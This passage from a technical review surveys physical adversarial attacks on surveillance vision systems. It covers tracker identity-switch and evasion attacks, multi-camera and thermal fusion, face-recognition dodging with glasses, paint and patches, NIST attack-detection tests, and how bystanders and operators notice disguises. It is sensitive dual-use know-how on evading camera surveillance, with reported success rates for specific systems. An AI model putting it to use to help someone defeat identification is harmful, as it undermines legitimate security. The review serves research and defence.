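ByteTrack and DeepSORT need the detector's boxes to continue a path. ByteTrack's second pass helps only if there is a low-scoring box to match, and Huang and colleagues conclude that their pattern pushed scores too low even for this pass. A tracker can also lose someone for longer than the detector does. According to *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, ByteTrack uses low-scoring boxes to continue active paths but needs a high-scoring box to revive a lost one. If the wearer's score drops to 0.1 and recovers to 0.5, the detector finds them again,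 but their path stays lost because the score is still below the default threshold of 0.6.

ByteTrack and DeepSORT both rely on the detector, so that dependence doesn't explain why ByteTrack failed more often. The thresholds may have contributed. In its original paper, DeepSORT accepted every box that scored above 0.3.

QDTrack learns to compare many regions of one frame with many regions of another, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this partly compensates for missed detections. SiamRPN++ starts with a picture of the person and tracks them without a detector, by searching each new frame for the area that looks most similar. If the person wears the pattern from the start, the pattern is part of what the tracker searches for.

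SiamRPN++ still can't replace the others, because it follows one person, whom somebody or something has to point out first. In an automatic system, the detector usually does this. Trackers of this type also have their own weaknesses. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack, AttrackZone, that used a projector in dark surroundings to take control of the box that such a tracker draws.

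AdvReal broke paths more often than AdvSerial did, but usually for less time. DeepSORT's paths had an average of 22.4 interruptions with AdvReal, 5.3 with AdvSerial and 3.3 without a pattern. Whether many short breaks or one long break is worse depends on the alert rule. Short breaks could keep resetting a timer that measures how long someone has stood at a door, while a long break could hide an entire crossing.

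### Attacks on identity

A tracker can also fail when the detector finds everyone. When two people pass close to each other, the tracker compares the total mismatch of each possible pairing between existing labels and new detections. If the correct pairing has mismatches of 0.5 and 0.4 (0.9 in total) and the swapped pairing has 0.3 and 0.4 (0.7 in total), the tracker chooses the swapped one, and each person continues under the other's label. A guard following a suspect on screen may then be following a bystander.

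Jia and colleagues showed in 2019 that a brief attack can cause a lasting tracking error. Their attack removed an object's true box and created a false one slightly to the side. The tracker, which uses predicted motion to bridge gaps in detection, treated the false box as movement and shifted its prediction in the wrong direction. When the true box returned, it was too far from the prediction to match, so the error persisted. On recorded driving video, attacking three consecutive frames succeeded almost every time, while attacks that only suppressed detections succeeded at most 25% of the time.

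That attack was digital, and Wang and colleagues note that later work questioned whether a patch could remove one box and create another at the same time. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack using a printed patch 50 centimetres wide. The patch makes the detector draw an extra box that overlaps the person's own, and the tracker may give the person's identity to the extra box. In the filmed demonstrations, identities changed within 30 frames, while plain white, plain black and ordinary picture patches of the same size did not cause this. The adversarial patches worked only between 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera and generally within about 15 degrees of head-on. The reported success rates come only from digital tests.

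Wang and colleagues attacked trackers through movement alone, without a pattern. The attacker moves near another person in a way that a tracker assuming steady motion handles badly. In 100 simulated trials of a surveillance scene, a computer-controlled attacker with full knowledge of SORT, a simple tracker, transferred its own identity to the other person every time. The same method succeeded against five other trackers in 74% to 93% of cases. None of the six trackers confused the two people in simulated crossings without an attack.

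The researchers then filmed real people on a terrace with a rooftop camera and used YOLOv5 to detect them. The attacker didn't know which tracker the system used and couldn't calculate an exact path. For comparison, the researchers also filmed pairs of people whose paths crossed at random. The identity errors were:

| Tracker | Similar clothes, attack | Similar clothes, no attack | Different clothes, attack | Different clothes, no attack |
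|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 30% | 8% | 32.5% | 6% |
| ByteTrack | 40% | 12% | 30% | 8% |
| OC-SORT | 27.5% | 6% | 32.5% | 6% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 45% | 14% | 22.5% | 10% |
| BoT-SORT | 6.5% | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| StrongSORT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last three trackers also compare people's appearance. This helped Deep OC-SORT when the two people dressed differently, but the tracker still made more than twice as many errors under attack as without one. StrongSORT failed in 84% of the simulated attacks but made no errors on the terrace. The researchers attribute this to its more flexible motion model and its way of filling short gaps. Each figure comes from only a few dozen trials, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but large ones, such as ByteTrack's 40% against 12%, probably are not.

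This attack needs another person nearby and doesn't hide anyone, so it matters mainly for systems that follow a particular person or attach a history to each path.

Some newer trackers carry a learned summary of each person from one frame to the next, rather than matching boxes frame by frame. This smooths over isolated errors, but Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Out of Sight, Out of Track* that it is also a weakness, because a corrupted summary affects every later frame. Their attacks increased identity switches more than tenfold in some tests. The attacks altered the video digitally or simulated interference with the camera's sensor, and none was tested with an object worn or carried in front of a real camera.

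### What a second camera adds

Suppose each of two cameras has a 30% chance of missing someone in patterned clothes for an entire crossing. If the failures are independent, both cameras miss the person in 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of crossings. If both run the same model, and the same weakness in that model causes every miss, they fail together and the figure stays at 30%. Most sites probably fall between these two cases. If the second camera misses the person in 80% of the crossings the first one misses, both miss the person in 24% of crossings.

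Two cameras side by side record nearly the same picture, so their failures should be closely correlated. Cameras on opposite sides of a yard record the front and back of the same clothes, and some patterns that work from the front fail from behind. For this reason, Huang and colleagues recommend overlapping views from different directions, but they didn't test such a setup.

Sparse4D-v3 combines several cameras and successive frames to locate objects around a car. In a test on a public driving dataset, it failed in 36% of cases without an attack and in 66% with AdvSerial. AdvReal and T-SEA had almost no effect, but the older AdvTshirt raised the failure rate to 65%. Combining views therefore stopped some patterns but not others. But a car's cameras mostly point in different directions, so the test provides little evidence about two cameras that watch the same person from opposite sides.

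Running a different model on each camera can also make the cameras less likely to fail together, though it's hard to say by how much. In one test by Huang and colleagues, patterns computed for YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 4% to 30% of cases, but in another of their tests, a pattern computed for YOLOv2 succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 79%. When tested against the YOLOv2 pattern, YOLOv8n, a small version of a newer detector, found 64% of people, while the equally small YOLOv12n found 92%. Models from the same family may share weaknesses. For example, a pattern computed for YOLOv5 defeated YOLOv2 87% of the time.

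Changing only the make of camera is less promising, since attackers can design one patch for many kinds of camera processing.

A second camera can also help a tracker tell people apart, because two people who overlap in one camera's picture may be well separated in another's. Wang and colleagues suggest using several cameras to estimate how far away each person is, so that the tracker doesn't confuse people whose boxes overlap. They haven't tested this defence against their attack.

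If the cameras' views don't overlap, the second camera may detect the person later but can't fill the gap in the first one's video. The software then has to use appearance and timing to judge whether the person who left one view is the person who entered the next. A missed detection or a swapped identity in the first view can carry over into the second.

### Pairing a colour camera with a thermal one

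A colour camera and a thermal camera record different physical properties, so their failures should be less correlated than those of two colour cameras. A printed pattern may defeat the colour detector and leave the thermal one working, although a thermal camera adds little on a warm evening.

The benefit also depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose a pattern makes the colour detector miss the wearer 70% of the time, while the thermal detector misses them 20% of the time, independently:

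| Rule for reporting a person | Calculation | Chance of missing the wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector is enough | 0.70 × 0.20 | 14% |
| Both detectors must agree | 1 − 0.30 × 0.80 | 76% |

Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms, but the attacker then has to defeat only one of them, so the pair misses the wearer more often than the colour camera would alone. Many systems instead feed both images into one model. That model may learn to rely mainly on one image, so having two sensors doesn't guarantee two independent chances of detection.

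Researchers have already made single patches and garments that work against both visible and infrared cameras. A review by Dela Cruz and colleagues describes three examples. Xingxing Wei's group demonstrated a patch for visible and infrared detectors in the physical world in 2023. Jiahuan Long's group, which also made PapMOT, followed in 2025 with CDUPatch, designed to work across more detectors and scenes, and in 2026 with clothing that the wearer activates by heat. The review gives no success rates, so it is evidence that such attacks are possible but can't be used to estimate how often they work. The visible-thermal clothes that evaded detectors in tests on volunteers are further evidence that these attacks are possible.

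None of these results shows how long the evasion lasts in a system that also tracks people. An attack on both sensors has to keep working on each of them as the wearer moves, and the two may detect the wearer again at different times. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between the sensors as a warning sign. If the thermal camera follows a person for several seconds while the colour camera detects nobody, the software could flag the difference instead of averaging the two outputs. This check would miss an attack that defeats both sensors at once.

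## Attacks on face recognition

A coat that hides someone's body from a detector can leave their face visible to a face matcher. To stay unidentified, the wearer also has to defeat the matcher, which works differently from a detector.

### How a face matcher decides

The software finds the face, then crops and turns it to a standard position. A neural network converts the result into a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. During training, the network learns to give similar vectors to pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones to pictures of different people. Most matchers then compare two vectors by their cosine similarity:

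similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so that only their directions count. Two identical faces score 1, and two strangers usually score close to 0. The system reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a matcher uses only three numbers and a threshold of 0.5. Its stored vectors are (1, 0, 0) for Anna and (0, 1, 0) for Ben. Anna walks up to the camera three times:

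| Anna's face | Vector | Similarity to Anna | Similarity to Ben | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | (0.80, 0.00, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.00 | Match with Anna |
| First pattern | (0.40, 0.10, 0.91) | 0.40 | 0.10 | No match |
| Second pattern | (0.40, 0.55, 0.73) | 0.40 | 0.55 | Match with Ben |

To avoid a match, which researchers call dodging, Anna only has to push the first number below 0.5, whatever happens to the other two. To impersonate Ben, she has to raise the second number from 0 to above 0.5, and changes in any other direction don't help. With hundreds of numbers, there are many more directions that don't help, so impersonating a chosen person is usually harder than dodging.

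A threshold of 0.6 would stop the impersonation but make dodging easier, because Anna's similarity to her own stored vector would not have to fall as far. An operator therefore can't protect against both attacks by moving the threshold.

### Gates and watchlists

ISO/IEC (2023), the international standard on presentation attacks, distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A biometric impostor wants to be recognised as someone else, and a biometric concealer wants to avoid being matched to anyone in the system's database. Impostors are the main concern at a gate that admits authorised people, while concealers are the main concern at a street camera that searches for people on a watchlist.

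| | Gate | Street watchlist camera |
|---|---|---|
| Stored faces | One claimed identity, or a list of authorised people | Everyone on the watchlist |
| Conditions | Short range, steady light, one person facing the camera | Changing distance, angle and light, often several people in view |
| What the attacker needs | One accepted picture | No match in any usable picture |
| If the software recognises nobody | The gate stays closed | The person walks on |

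Extra pictures help an impostor, who needs only one to be accepted, but hurt a concealer, who has to defeat the matcher in all of them. If an impostor has a 5% chance of acceptance per picture, ten independent pictures give them a 40% chance of getting in, which is a good reason to limit attempts at a gate. If a concealer's pattern defeats the matcher in 65% of pictures, it defeats it in all ten only about 1% of the time. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so the concealer's real chance is higher.

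Street conditions can also help a person trying to avoid recognition. Many street cameras record far fewer than the 500 pixels per metre that the current surveillance standard requires to confirm a known person's identity. A distant, blurred face gets a lower match score even without an attack, so an attack can push it below the match threshold with a smaller reduction.

Larger watchlists produce more false alerts. If two strangers have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a passer-by has about a 1% chance of falsely matching someone on a list of 10,000, so 20,000 passers-by would trigger about 200 false alerts. An operator who raises the match threshold to reduce them makes dodging easier.

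### Printed eyeglasses, 2016 to 2019

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues tested their printed eyeglass frames on three members of their own team. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows. The two face recognition systems the researchers attacked chose from fixed lists of 10 and 143 people, including the wearers. The frames made the software name someone else in 80% to 100% of pictures. Impersonation of a chosen person succeeded in 16% to 100% of pictures, but it never succeeded in two of the six cases when the team also required the software's confidence to exceed a threshold.

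The group then trained a network to design frames that look more like real glasses. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) reports tests with the same kind of room, three wearers and four matchers, which makes 12 combinations. The researchers had full knowledge of each matcher and checked about 75 video frames per combination:

| Attack | Average success | Range |
|---|---|---|
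| Dodging | 97% | 81–100% |
| Impersonation, any confidence | 68% | 3–100% |
| Impersonation, above a confidence threshold | 37% | 0–96% |

The impersonation figures overstate how well the attack would work for someone who has to pass as a particular employee and can't switch targets. If a wearer could not pass as the first randomly chosen target, the researchers tried another, and they did so in 8 of the 12 combinations.

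The group also retested its 2016 design. For one of the three wearers, it never achieved dodging against three of the four matchers, but it worked in at least 82% of frames for the other two. With so few wearers, one person's face can change the result considerably.

In a separate lighting test, the wearers kept their heads still while the light varied between about 110 and 850 lux, roughly the range from a dim corridor to a bright shop. The new eyeglass frames dodged recognition in 75% to 100% of video frames. The tests showed that a small accessory could defeat the face matchers of the time when used indoors, but they did not include a walking person or a large watchlist.

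### Masks, projected light and face paint

A fabric mask has room for a much larger pattern than a pair of glasses. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) cites a patterned mask that cut identification by a security camera to about 3%. Some of that effect must come from the cloth itself, which hides the lower face regardless of the pattern.

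*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes masks optimised to impersonate someone and look realistic, which researchers tested on commercial platforms and in print. Another survey, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), describes how projecting patterns of light onto the faces of 50 people revealed weaknesses in two open-source systems and one commercial system.

Earlier make-up attacks mostly aimed at impersonation and often needed a new design for each wearer. *Adversarial Camouflage* instead tests face-paint patterns meant to work on anyone. The researchers painted 20 people with a random pattern and two computed ones, and took 1,120 photographs in five poses, at two distances and in consistent light. They then measured how often ten matchers recognised two photographs as showing the same person. Six of the matchers and the average for all ten show how much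 the results varied:

| Matcher | No paint | Random pattern | Best computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, first version | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| FaceNet, second version | 100% | 91% | 49% |
| IResNet50 | 99% | 96% | 80% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97% | 91% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The best pattern lowered average accuracy by 19 points, and the random pattern accounted for about 5 of those. In a simulation that used an image generator to paint the faces, the same best pattern had cut accuracy to 26%. The simulation correctly predicted which of the three patterns would work best but greatly overestimated its effect.

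The paper concludes that vision transformers, a newer type of network that includes TransFace, resist the patterns much better than older convolutional networks. The photographs only partly support this, because IResNet18, a small convolutional network, recognised painted faces more often than any of the three transformers. An operator should therefore test the particular matcher rather than rely on its network type.

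The conditions favoured the matchers. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and the researchers set each matcher's threshold using pictures of the same participants without paint. Even when the paint didn't prevent a match, it often moved the score closer to the threshold, so the match could have failed with a poorer picture or a stricter threshold. Several participants also reported that they couldn't unlock their phones with the paint on. The researchers suggest that the phones used stricter thresholds, and expect the paint to work better in searches of very large databases, but they tested neither idea.

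### A forehead patch on people who walk

Kaznacheev and colleagues tested a printed grey patch on the foreheads of ten people. Each walked towards a camera for 60-second recordings while moving their head by up to 15 degrees. The researchers computed the patch from the similarity scores of ArcFace, a widely used matcher, without access to its weights. They added ten ordinary pictures of each participant to a public database of faces and measured how often the matcher misidentified the person in a frame:

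| Light and database | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors, first database | 63% | 92% |
| Daylight, first database | 66% | 96% |
| Indoors, second database | 67% | 99% |
| Daylight, second database | 72% | 99% |

The researchers didn't use FaceNet to compute the patch, so its higher failure rate looks like remarkably strong transfer. Their tests on image files suggest a simpler explanation. These tests compared the patch with a plain rectangle and with a piece of another person's forehead pasted in the same place:

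| Covering on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2% | 16% | 29% |
| Another person's forehead | 6% | 68% | 58% |
| Computed patch | 81% | 86% | 99% |

Against FaceNet, someone else's forehead produced most of the effect without any computed pattern. Face paint also worked better against FaceNet than against the other matchers, so a high success rate against FaceNet is weak evidence that a pattern would defeat other software. The ArcFace result is more informative, because almost all of the effect on image files came from the pattern.

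The video results include no walks without the patch, so it is unclear how many frames the matchers would have got wrong without it. The daylight figures need particular caution because the paper's list of limitations describes the physical tests as indoor only.

The attack needed about 10,000 similarity scores. Commercial services limit how fast customers can request scores, which would slow an attacker down. The limit does not affect an attacker who computes a patch on their own copy of a public matcher and relies on the patch transferring to the target system.

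### A commercial camera

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial face recognition camera whose software they couldn't inspect. They computed patterns on three public face matchers and displayed them on a phone, which volunteers held in front of their lower face. For each method, five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, making 125 attempts. The two versions of the paper's new method stopped the camera from identifying the person in 56% and 48% of attempts, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier methods.

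The researchers report that the camera still recognised people who held up a black, white or randomly patterned screen. The phone's position in front of the mouth therefore can't explain the result by itself. The difference between 56% and 48% could easily be chance, and because all the attempts came from five people, the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 125 independent attempts.

The same patterns lowered the similarity score on Face++, a commercial online service, from 1 to about 0.76 and 0.78. The older methods lowered it to between about 0.78 and 0.80. The number of matches such a reduction would prevent depends on the threshold a customer chooses.

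At a gate, this attack would usually only deny entry to an authorised person. It would be more useful against a watchlist, but the attacker would have to keep the phone in place while walking, in view of other people and at distances the experiment didn't cover. The experiment is still the most direct evidence here that patterns computed on public matchers can work against a product the attackers know nothing about.

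### Software that looks for attacks

Some systems check a picture for signs of a presentation attack before or after they compare the face. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's test of such software. The test covered 82 algorithms from 45 developers, and 27 of the algorithms could look for people trying to hide their identity. The algorithms received about 20,000 pictures of attacks and 21,000 ordinary pictures.

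Each algorithm gives a picture a suspicion score, and a threshold turns the score into an alarm. NIST set each threshold to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary pictures, then counted the attacks that the algorithm missed. To discourage developers from tuning their software to the test, it kept six of the nine attack types secret. The results for concealment were:

| Type of attack | Missed by the best algorithm | Missed by the tenth best |
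|---|---|---|
| Protective face mask | 0% | 51% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | 0% | 82% |
| Printed photo or tablet | 1% | 51% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 5% | 68% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | 5% | 41% |
| Printed photo or tablet, edges out of view | 6% | 83% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | 12% | 64% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 13% | 55% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 14% | 84% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 62% | 90% |

No single algorithm achieved all the results in the middle column. The algorithm that caught every example of type 5 missed 57% of the silicone masks and 82% of type 4. Mei Ngan, who led the study, says in NIST's *What's Wrong With This Picture?* that some algorithms could catch two or three types but "none caught them all". Adding the scores of four good algorithms worked better than using the best single one for most types of concealment. Many algorithms also did better with video than with a still picture.

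An average over attack types would hide these gaps. The companion ISO/IEC standard on testing (2023) gives the example of a system that catches 90% of attacks overall but misses every attack of one type, which an attacker could then use every time. It also warns that error rates measured with one set of attack objects may not apply to another. NIST's results for silicone masks are therefore weak evidence about face paint or patterned glasses.

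Attackers can also compute a pattern to evade the detection software itself. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* describes a detector that caught every attack in its first test. The researchers then designed glasses to defeat both the detector and the matcher, and every dodging attempt succeeded in tests on image files.

NIST's pictures show cooperative people in the centre of the frame, looking at a fixed camera. Street video would be harder to analyse, and even a 1% false alarm rate would flag 200 of 20,000 ordinary passers-by. The software also can't determine why someone has covered their face, so it may treat a person with a scarf over their nose in January the same as someone hiding their identity.

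### Plain coverings

Covering a small part of the face without a computed pattern does little against good matchers. The plain forehead rectangle defeated ArcFace in only 2% of cases, and the blank phone screen didn't stop the commercial camera. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, the matchers were on average about 2 percentage points more accurate when the painted participants kept their glasses on. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that accessories designed by hand, such as glasses with lights, usually defeat only simple recognition software.

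Covering most of the face removes the information that the matcher needs. *Adversarial Camouflage* acknowledges that covering the face would usually give simpler and stronger anonymity than the face paint it proposes. A computed pattern is therefore mainly useful where a covered face would attract attention or break a rule. For example, a guard at a gate can ask a visitor to take off a mask. But on a cold street, a scarf or mask may draw less attention than a painted face, and staff alerted to a covered face still don't know whose it is.

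A hat hides more of the face when the camera is higher. If a cap's peak sticks out 7 centimetres and the wearer's face is 1.6 metres above the ground, the peak hides nearly 5 centimetres of the face from a camera 5 metres up and 5 metres away. Lowering the camera to 2.5 metres reduces this to little more than 1 centimetre. An operator who needs to identify faces can therefore recover part of what a hat hides by mounting the camera lower, which also gives a more frontal view of people without hats.

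## Detection by bystanders and camera operators

A scarf, painted face or patterned shirt meant to evade a camera may go unnoticed by some observers but attract the attention of others. Passers-by and guards may see the person directly, operators may watch them on live video, and reviewers may go through the recording later.

### Four kinds of observer

| | What they see | How long they look | What they may find suspicious | What they can do |
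|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passers-by | The person at close range and in full detail | A few seconds, usually while thinking about something else | Odd clothes or behaviour, though they rarely know who is allowed to be there | Stare, comment, tell a guard or call the police |
| Guards on site | The same, plus how the person behaves over time | Seconds, or minutes once they are suspicious | A covered face, evasive behaviour, a stranger in a staff area | Ask questions, have a face uncovered, refuse entry |
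| Operators of live video | A small picture, often from above and among many others | A second or two, unless something draws their attention | Movement in a closed area, or a person the software has not marked | Zoom in, switch cameras, send a guard |
| Later reviewers | The same video, which they can pause and enlarge | As long as they like, if they have a reason to look | Anything connected with the incident | Find the same clothes on other cameras and help identify the wearer |

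People at the scene see much finer detail than the detector receives. A person with normal eyesight can make out details about 3 millimetres apart at 10 metres. At that distance, one pixel of the example camera's full frame covers about 10 millimetres, and one pixel of the shrunken frame covers 31. People can also see the broad, high-contrast areas that survive shrinking from across a street. An attacker therefore can't count on distance to hide a pattern from people while it still works on the detector.

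At night, clothes that look plain to passers-by may show strong light and dark areas on the operator's screen, because the camera can record near-infrared light that people can't see.

An operator's main limitation is time. If one operator divides their attention evenly among 16 camera views, someone who is visible for 20 seconds gets about 1.25 seconds of it. Many control rooms rely on software alerts to direct operators' attention, so an attack that suppresses the alert may also keep the operator from looking. But some systems draw the detector's boxes on the live video, so an operator looking at the right screen will see a person without a box, a clue that passers-by don't have.

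Reviewers see the footage too late to stop a crossing, but a bold pattern makes the wearer easier to trace. Even if the tracker lost the wearer repeatedly, a reviewer can search the other recordings by eye for the same unusual jumper.

### CV Dazzle

A disguise that defeats software can make its wearer easier for people to spot. CV Dazzle, short for "computer vision dazzle", is a style of bold make-up and asymmetric hair that the artist Adam Harvey popularised around 2010. It covers some facial features and changes the apparent shape or colour of others, and is meant to stop software from detecting a face. It had some success against common face detectors, and protesters in several movements have worn it.

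Operators watching security footage can easily spot the make-up, however, and the wearer can't blend into a crowd. If one of 500 marchers has a blue triangle painted across her cheek, the software may fail to find her face. But an operator can describe her to officers on the street in a few words, which would be much harder if her face were unpainted. The make-up would single her out less if many of the marchers wore it. It has also become less effective as face recognition has improved.

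The computed face paint in *Adversarial Camouflage* is also plainly visible. Other researchers have tried to design make-up that looks ordinary. For *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28 each walked along a corridor three times, once without make-up, once with computed make-up and once with random but natural-looking make-up. The third walk was a useful control for the effect of wearing any make-up at all. But the walks tested face recognition software, not the reactions of people in the corridor. In some places, even natural-looking make-up on a man will attract attention.

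### How natural people find the patterns

Researchers usually test whether an attack is inconspicuous by showing people pictures and asking them to score how natural the pictures look. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) did this with their computed eyeglass frames, and Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) did it with altered pictures of everyday objects. The 2020 paper is also called *Adversarial Camouflage* but is unrelated to face paint. Its attack, AdvCam, disguises the computed pattern as something ordinary, such as stains on a sign or a logo on a shirt.

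Three studies tested designs for clothing. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, presented AdvCaT, a computed pattern that resembles military-style camouflage. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make patches that look like ordinary pictures of, for example, a dog or a car. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, used an older type of generator and needed only the detector's outputs.

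| Study | Participants and question | Conspicuous attack | Attack meant to look natural | Ordinary design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues, glasses | 301 people: real or computer-generated? | 34% "real" | 45% "real" | 61% "real" |
| Duan and colleagues, objects | 130 people: natural and realistic, or not? | 19% "natural" | 81% "natural" | Not reported |
| Hu and colleagues, T-shirts | 93 people: how natural, from 1 to 7? | Five patterns, all significantly below 4.89 | 4.89 | 5.05 and 6.08 |
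| Lin and colleagues, patches | 114 people: natural or unnatural? | 3% "natural" | 69% "natural" | Nearly 100% "natural" |
| Lapid and colleagues, patches | 40 people: how natural, from 1 to 7, converted to percentages? | 15% | 72% | Not reported |

In every study, people found the disguised attacks more natural than the conspicuous ones. Where researchers included ordinary designs, people found those more natural still. The percentages are hard to compare because the studies asked different questions about different things.

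Sharif and colleagues told participants that they were developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns, then showed each of them 15 real and 15 attack designs in random order. The pictures were flat and all had the same frame shape, so only the colouring varied. Printable attack designs passed as real 45% of the time, which should be compared with 61% for the real designs. The most convincing 14% of the printable designs passed as real at least 60% of the time, about as often as the better half of the real ones. An attacker needs only one convincing pair, so the average understates how ordinary the best attack can look.

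Duan and colleagues collected 1,953 answers and showed each picture alone, which is closer to everyday life than a side-by-side comparison. They reported no score for unaltered pictures, so it is unclear whether a naturalness score of 81% is normal for that audience or well below normal. They also tested faint digital changes, which 77% of answers called natural. The gap between 77% and 81% could easily be chance. More importantly, the faint changes had to be eight times as strong to work in one of the printed tests, and in another they failed even at that strength. A good naturalness score for an image file therefore may not hold for a printed object.

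Each score from Lin and colleagues appears to come from a single picture. The conspicuous patch scored 2.63%, an older natural-looking patch 14.03% and their own patch 69.29%, which match 3, 16 and 79 votes out of 114. Participants had also seen examples of what the researchers meant by a naturalistic patch before they voted.

Lapid and colleagues used three patches per method, and the scores within each method varied widely. The older natural-looking patches scored 25%, 54% and 100%, and one conspicuous patch scored 0%. All 40 people are unlikely to have given one patch the lowest possible rating and another the highest, so the researchers may have rescaled the ratings so that the worst patch scored 0% and the best scored 100%. In that case, 72% would show only how natural a patch looked compared with the other eight tested.

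The last two studies both tested patches from two earlier methods. NatPatch, the older natural-looking design, scored 14% in one study and an average of 60% in the other. The patches by Thys and colleagues scored 3% and 15%. A naturalness score depends heavily on the pictures chosen and how the question is asked, so it is more useful for ranking designs within a study than for predicting how people will react to them.

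The T-shirt study came closest to what a bystander sees, because Hu and colleagues put every pattern on the same computer-generated garment. Participants saw all eight shirts on one page. AdvCaT scored only 0.16 points below one of the two ordinary textures, but more than a point below the other. It resembles real camouflage clothing, which is an advantage on a street where people wear such clothes. A matching camouflage shirt and trousers might still draw a guard's attention in a bank lobby, but that can't be tested with a picture of a shirt on a plain page.

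### Studies from 2025

*IAP* (2025) describes a digital patch designed to be invisible. The researchers recruited 28 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom already knew about adversarial examples. Each saw 20 pairs of pictures and said whether the left one, the right one, both or neither contained an attack. They correctly picked out the new patch in 4.2% of pairs and a conventional one in 94.5%. This is strong evidence that the change is hard to see, because the participants were experts and had the original picture for comparison, which bystanders do not. But the result applies to image files, and the physical patterns that work on clothing are clearly visible.

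*FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on camera drones that follow a person. The attacker opens a patterned umbrella that makes the drone come too close. In the paper's survey of 200 people in the United States, 78.6% said that an umbrella on a dry day would not seem abnormal to them. When shown several umbrellas, about 13% found the adversarial one eye-catching, the third-highest share in the group. It seemed suspicious to 5.9%, while 26.7% said that none of the umbrellas was suspicious.

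If each participant could give only one answer, about two-thirds chose a different umbrella as suspicious. Asking people to look for something suspicious probably leads many of them to find it. The researchers conclude that the public would not be suspicious of the umbrella in use. They may well be right, but the survey tested opinions about pictures, not reactions to a person holding an umbrella near a drone. The umbrella has one advantage over clothing because it stays folded until the attacker needs it.

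### From a rating to a report

To expose an attacker, a bystander must look at the person, find something odd, decide that it matters, and tell someone who can act. For example, if 40% of passers-by look properly at someone wearing an adversarial shirt, 20% of those find the shirt odd, and 5% of those report it, the chance of a report from any one passer-by is 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.4%. Naturalness studies measure only something like the second step, in people who have been asked to look.

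Adversarial patterns can seem more noticeable than they are. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes between basketball players in a video. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit or, in another version, a woman with an umbrella walking through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. The viewers were watching the scene but were busy with another task, as most people on a street are.

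Ratings can also make patterns seem less noticeable than they are. A picture of a shirt leaves out the season, the place and the wearer's behaviour. A person who keeps turning to face a camera, or who opens an umbrella indoors, may look odd whatever the pattern. Guards and passers-by can take a second look, while someone in an online study has little reason to. Participants in the eyeglasses study took three minutes on average to judge 30 designs, or at most six seconds per design.

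Camera operators are supposed to be watching, but people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered pictures for particular objects missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. On most sites, people wearing adversarial patterns would be far rarer than the objects in that study.

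These laboratory results do not give a miss rate for a control room. Real operators take breaks, know their site and can see movement, which attracts attention. An operator who has never heard of adversarial clothing may also look straight at a patterned shirt without recognizing it as an attack.

### How many passers-by does it take?

An odd-looking person may go unreported even in a busy street. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people pass the wearer and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting them. The chance that nobody reports them is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%, so the chance of at least one report is about 87%.

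But the passers-by are not independent, because they all see the same person. If the clothes look ordinary, they look ordinary to nearly everyone. The average chance of a report can be 1% in very different ways:

| Chance that each passer-by reports the wearer | Chance of at least one report from 200 passers-by |
|---|---|
| 1% for every wearer | 87% |
| 2% for half of all wearers, 0% for the rest | 49% |
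| 10% for one wearer in ten, 0% for the rest | 10% |

In all three cases, 200 passers-by make two reports on average. In the last case, though, all the reports concern the 10% of wearers who look very strange, and nobody reports the other 90%.

People also tend to be less likely to help when they believe others are present, which is called the bystander effect. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and then hear another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening too. If five people each act independently with a probability of 31%, the chance that at least one helps is 84%, about the same as for one person alone. In the example above, if the crowd lowered each passer-by's chance of reporting from 1%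 to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would fall from 87% to 18%.

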